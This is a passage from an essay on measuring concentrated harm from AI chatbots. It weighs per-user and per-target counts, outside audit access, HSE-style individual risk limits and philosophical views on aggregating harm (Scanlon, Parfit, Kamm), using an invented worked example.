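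Publishing several measures together makes them harder to game, because a trick that improves one often worsens another or leaves it unchanged. Splitting responses doesn't change the counts by session, user or target. If the one user's 100 harmful responses were spread evenly over ten accounts, the per-user maximum would fall to 10, but the number of users with a harmful output would rise from 181 to 190. Measuring risk to hypothetical people also helps. HSE notes that it prevents an employer from making a job look safe by replacing workers so often that nobody is exposed for long.

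A developer could still change what counts as harmful. To prevent that, it would have to publish its grading rules in advance and regrade a sample of old responses whenever the rules changed.

### Access for outsiders

None of this lets anyone outside the company check the figures. Outside researchers have two main ways to study private chats, and neither is good at finding concentrated harm.

One option is to work with the developer. For *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), Anthropic's staff ran Clio on 249,834 randomly sampled Claude.ai conversations. In August 2026, according to Annamalai and colleagues, Anthropic presented a pilot programme that lets external researchers run studies with Clio, and reported that a hired team of testers had failed to reidentify any users. But as with the sample of Grok's conversations, a random sample would miss most repeated harm. In the invented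 month, a 5% sample of sessions would have only a 1.4% chance of including two or more of the one user's four sessions.

The other way is to ask users for their chat histories. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories from people who agreed to share them for payment through a data company, which removed direct identifiers. Counting harm per user requires whole histories like these. But if one user in 10,000 suffers badly, a sample of 1,000 volunteers has less than a 10% chance of including even one such person, and people with the most distressing chats may be the least willing to share them.

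An auditor with access to the developer's systems would avoid both problems. The auditor could run the per-user and per-target counts, read everything that a random sample of people received, and publish only the totals. Readers would then have to trust the auditor instead of the developer.

### Minimising the total

Better measurement can't settle whether concentrated harm should count for more. Suppose the developer in the example can fix only one of the three groups next month, and the severity scores measure the damage each output does. The scattered outputs do 800 units of damage in total, or eight to each person affected. The one user and the outsider suffer 200 units each.

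Someone who wants to minimise total harm would help the scattered group first. The strongest argument for this is that everyone's suffering matters equally. Helping the one user first would prevent 200 units of harm but allow 800 units across 100 other people, who could reasonably ask why their harm counted for less.

Another argument appeals to what people would choose in advance. If every user faces the same risk and nobody knows who will be hurt, reducing total harm reduces everyone's expected harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this reasoning with Bob, a city-dweller killed in a traffic accident that was nobody's fault. Bob would have been better off if the city had banned driving, but before the accident he could sensibly have accepted a tiny risk of death in return for the benefits of living in a city with cars.

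This argument is weaker when people know that their risks differ. Someone with epilepsy who asks a chatbot about medicine has no reason to accept a policy just because it is good for the average user.

Minimising total harm requires a sum weighted by severity, because a harm rate does not measure severity. If repeated harm to the same person does disproportionate damage, even someone who cares only about the total also needs a count of harms for each person. It is uncertain from the bullying research whether repeated harm has this effect.

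### Limits on individual risk

HSE objects that comparing costs with benefits sets no upper limit on the risk that one person may face. Its framework therefore starts from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, and weighs costs against benefits only below a ceiling. Its guidelines for the risk of death are:

| Risk of death per year | HSE's guideline |
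|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable for workers, with rare exceptions |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them |
| Between the ceiling and 1 in a million | Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

"As low as reasonably practicable" means that a company must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) explains how ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, applies this rule. For high risks, ONR starts from a disproportion factor of ten, so a company may have to take a precaution that costs several times what its benefit is worth.

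The framework is old, but industry still widely relies on it to decide which risks are tolerable, according to the risk consultants Burnup and Smith. In 2025, HSE wrote that it had no intention of changing the principles.

Gas safety shows why a low average isn't enough. In the late 1990s the annual risk of death from gas, averaged over everyone in Great Britain, was 1 in 1,510,000, which HSE would normally regard as broadly acceptable. But some landlords skipped cheap safety checks and put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. HSE responded with firm enforcement and targeted publicity despite the low average. If 1% of the population had borne all the risk, each person's annual chance of death would have been 1 in 15,100, about 66 times the level HSE considers broadly acceptable.

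For a chatbot, a limit might be that no identifiable kind of user should have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of receiving ten or more harmful responses in a month. This limits the risk of harm, whereas a per-user maximum only records harm that occurred. In the example, one user in 10,000 received 100 harmful responses. If that user was one of 50 people with a serious illness who asked about their medicine, the observed rate in that group was 1 in 50. Because this is a single case, the true risk could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%, but even the low end is above the 0.1% limit. The right measure is therefore the share of people in each high-exposure group whose harm exceeds a threshold, backed by tests with hypothetical people.

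There is a good argument for a stricter limit on harm to targets. HSE's ceiling for the public is a tenth of its ceiling for workers, and the woman in the example didn't choose the product and gains nothing from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which an Amish farmer named Jeb rejects modern life and dies when debris falls from an aeroplane. One reply is that Jeb benefits from living in a society where everyone may pursue their own goals, even if some of those goals impose small risks on others. That could justify a small risk that a model will write something false about a stranger, but it is much less convincing as a defence of 100 insults.

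HSE acknowledges that individual limits can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases and spend too much on them. These limits also ignore how many people are exposed. If 100 million people each faced a 1 in 100,000 annual risk of death, each person's risk would be well below the ceiling for the public, yet about 1,000 people would die each year. HSE partly addresses this with a separate guideline that a major industrial site shouldn't have more than a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. A developer that adopted individual limits would also need to track total harm.

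### The man in the transmitter room

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon goes further and argues that small harms to many people can't outweigh a serious harm to one. *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) quotes his best-known example, in which electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in a television station's transmitter room. Jones is receiving extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes, and the match won't finish for another hour.

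Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. Under his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it, and they may object only to what the principle would do to individuals. No viewer can claim that missing 15 minutes of football is as bad as an hour of electric shocks. Having a million viewers doesn't make the objection stronger, because no one suffers their combined loss.

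Small harms can still add up when they fall on the same person, as Scanlon (2025) stresses in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*. One polluter's effect on someone's health may be trivial, but that person can object to the combined effect of thousands of polluters. Similarly, the outsider can object to all 100 mild outputs about her, even though each of the 80 users caused only one or two.

On this view, the developer should compare the 200 units of damage to the one user, or to the outsider, with the eight units to any one person in the scattered group. It should help either the user or the outsider, even if the scattered group had 10,000 people. To apply this view, the developer needs to report the maximum harm per user and per target, weighted by severity.

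Aggregationists, who think harms add up across individuals, have several replies. One is a chain of small steps. Most people would leave one person in agony to spare a million people agony that was almost as bad. By the same reasoning, they would leave those million people in agony to spare a far larger number something slightly milder. After enough steps, the harm is a brief annoyance. Anyone who accepts every step, and agrees that the steps combine, has to leave Jones in pain if enough people are watching. Scanlon's defenders have to reject one of the steps, and it is hard to say which. Aggregationists also argue that our intuitions about Jones are unreliable because nobody can really imagine a trillion annoyed viewers. Bertram, writing during the 2006 World Cup, doubted that most people share Scanlon's intuition.

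Other aggregationists would rescue Jones too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many rule consequentialists, who favour the general rules that would have the best results, argue that those rules would require us to save him. One reason might be that everyone benefits from knowing that others would come to their aid.

Comparing only the worst-off individuals also gives implausible results when the harms are close in size. Suppose a developer can protect either one user who would receive 100 harmful responses or 1,000 users who would receive 99 each. To lower the per-user maximum, the developer would have to protect the one user, even though this would lower it only from 100 to 99.

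Scanlon now considers his earlier treatment of numbers mistaken in several respects. If a rescuer can save either one stranger or several, he argues, the one person's reason to want rescue is balanced by the equal reason of someone in the larger group. The reasons of the others in the group make it unreasonable for the one to object to saving the group. This explains why numbers matter when people face equal harm. Scanlon adds that he has no general explanation of how many opposing reasons can together defeat one person's objection.

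Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, suggested a middle position, in which people have stronger claims the worse off they are. A developer could apply this by raising each person's total damage to a power *k* before adding up the results. If *k* is 1, this is the ordinary total and the scattered group comes first. If *k* is 2, the scattered group's score is 100 × 8² = 6,400 and the one user's is 200² = 40,000. The one user comes first once *k* exceeds about 1.43. The data don't determine *k*, but a developer that published its chosen value would at least let others criticise its moral judgement.

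| View | First priority in the example | Measure required |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise the total | Scattered group | Sum of damage over all outputs |
| Limit individual risk | Whichever kind of person is over the limit | Share above a threshold in the most exposed groups |
| Compare individuals' burdens (Scanlon) | The one user or the outsider | Per-user and per-target maximums, weighted by severity |
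| Give priority to the worse off (Parfit) | Depends on *k* | Weighted sum of each person's total |

### Before and after the victim is known

The right measure may also depend on when a developer has to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two ambulance policies devised by Frances Kamm. The first lets ambulances speed if that will save five patients for every pedestrian killed. The second also forbids drivers to brake for a particular pedestrian if the delay would kill the five patients on board. Many people accept the first policy and reject the second, although both save five people for each person killed.

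A developer deciding whether to release a model is closer to the first case. It doesn't yet know who will be hurt, so the expected total harm and the risk to the most exposed groups are reasonable guides. Once a counter shows that one account has received 40 harmful responses in a week, the developer is in the second case. A harm rate of only 0.03% doesn't justify leaving that person to receive 60 more. Per-user and per-target maximums are therefore most useful as alarms while a model is running, though they are too noisy for comparing releases.

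Treating known victims differently also has a drawback, as an example by Sophia Reibetanz shows. A hundred people are working in a field with a hidden mine that is certain to injure one of them badly. Only one other person can disarm it, and will certainly get pneumonia from doing so, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. Each worker faces only a 1% risk of injury, so a rule that compared known individuals' prospects would let the mine explode. A developer that acted only on its alarms would make the same mistake. It would help the one user in its log but neglect a fault certain to hurt 100 other people next month, because nobody could yet identify them.
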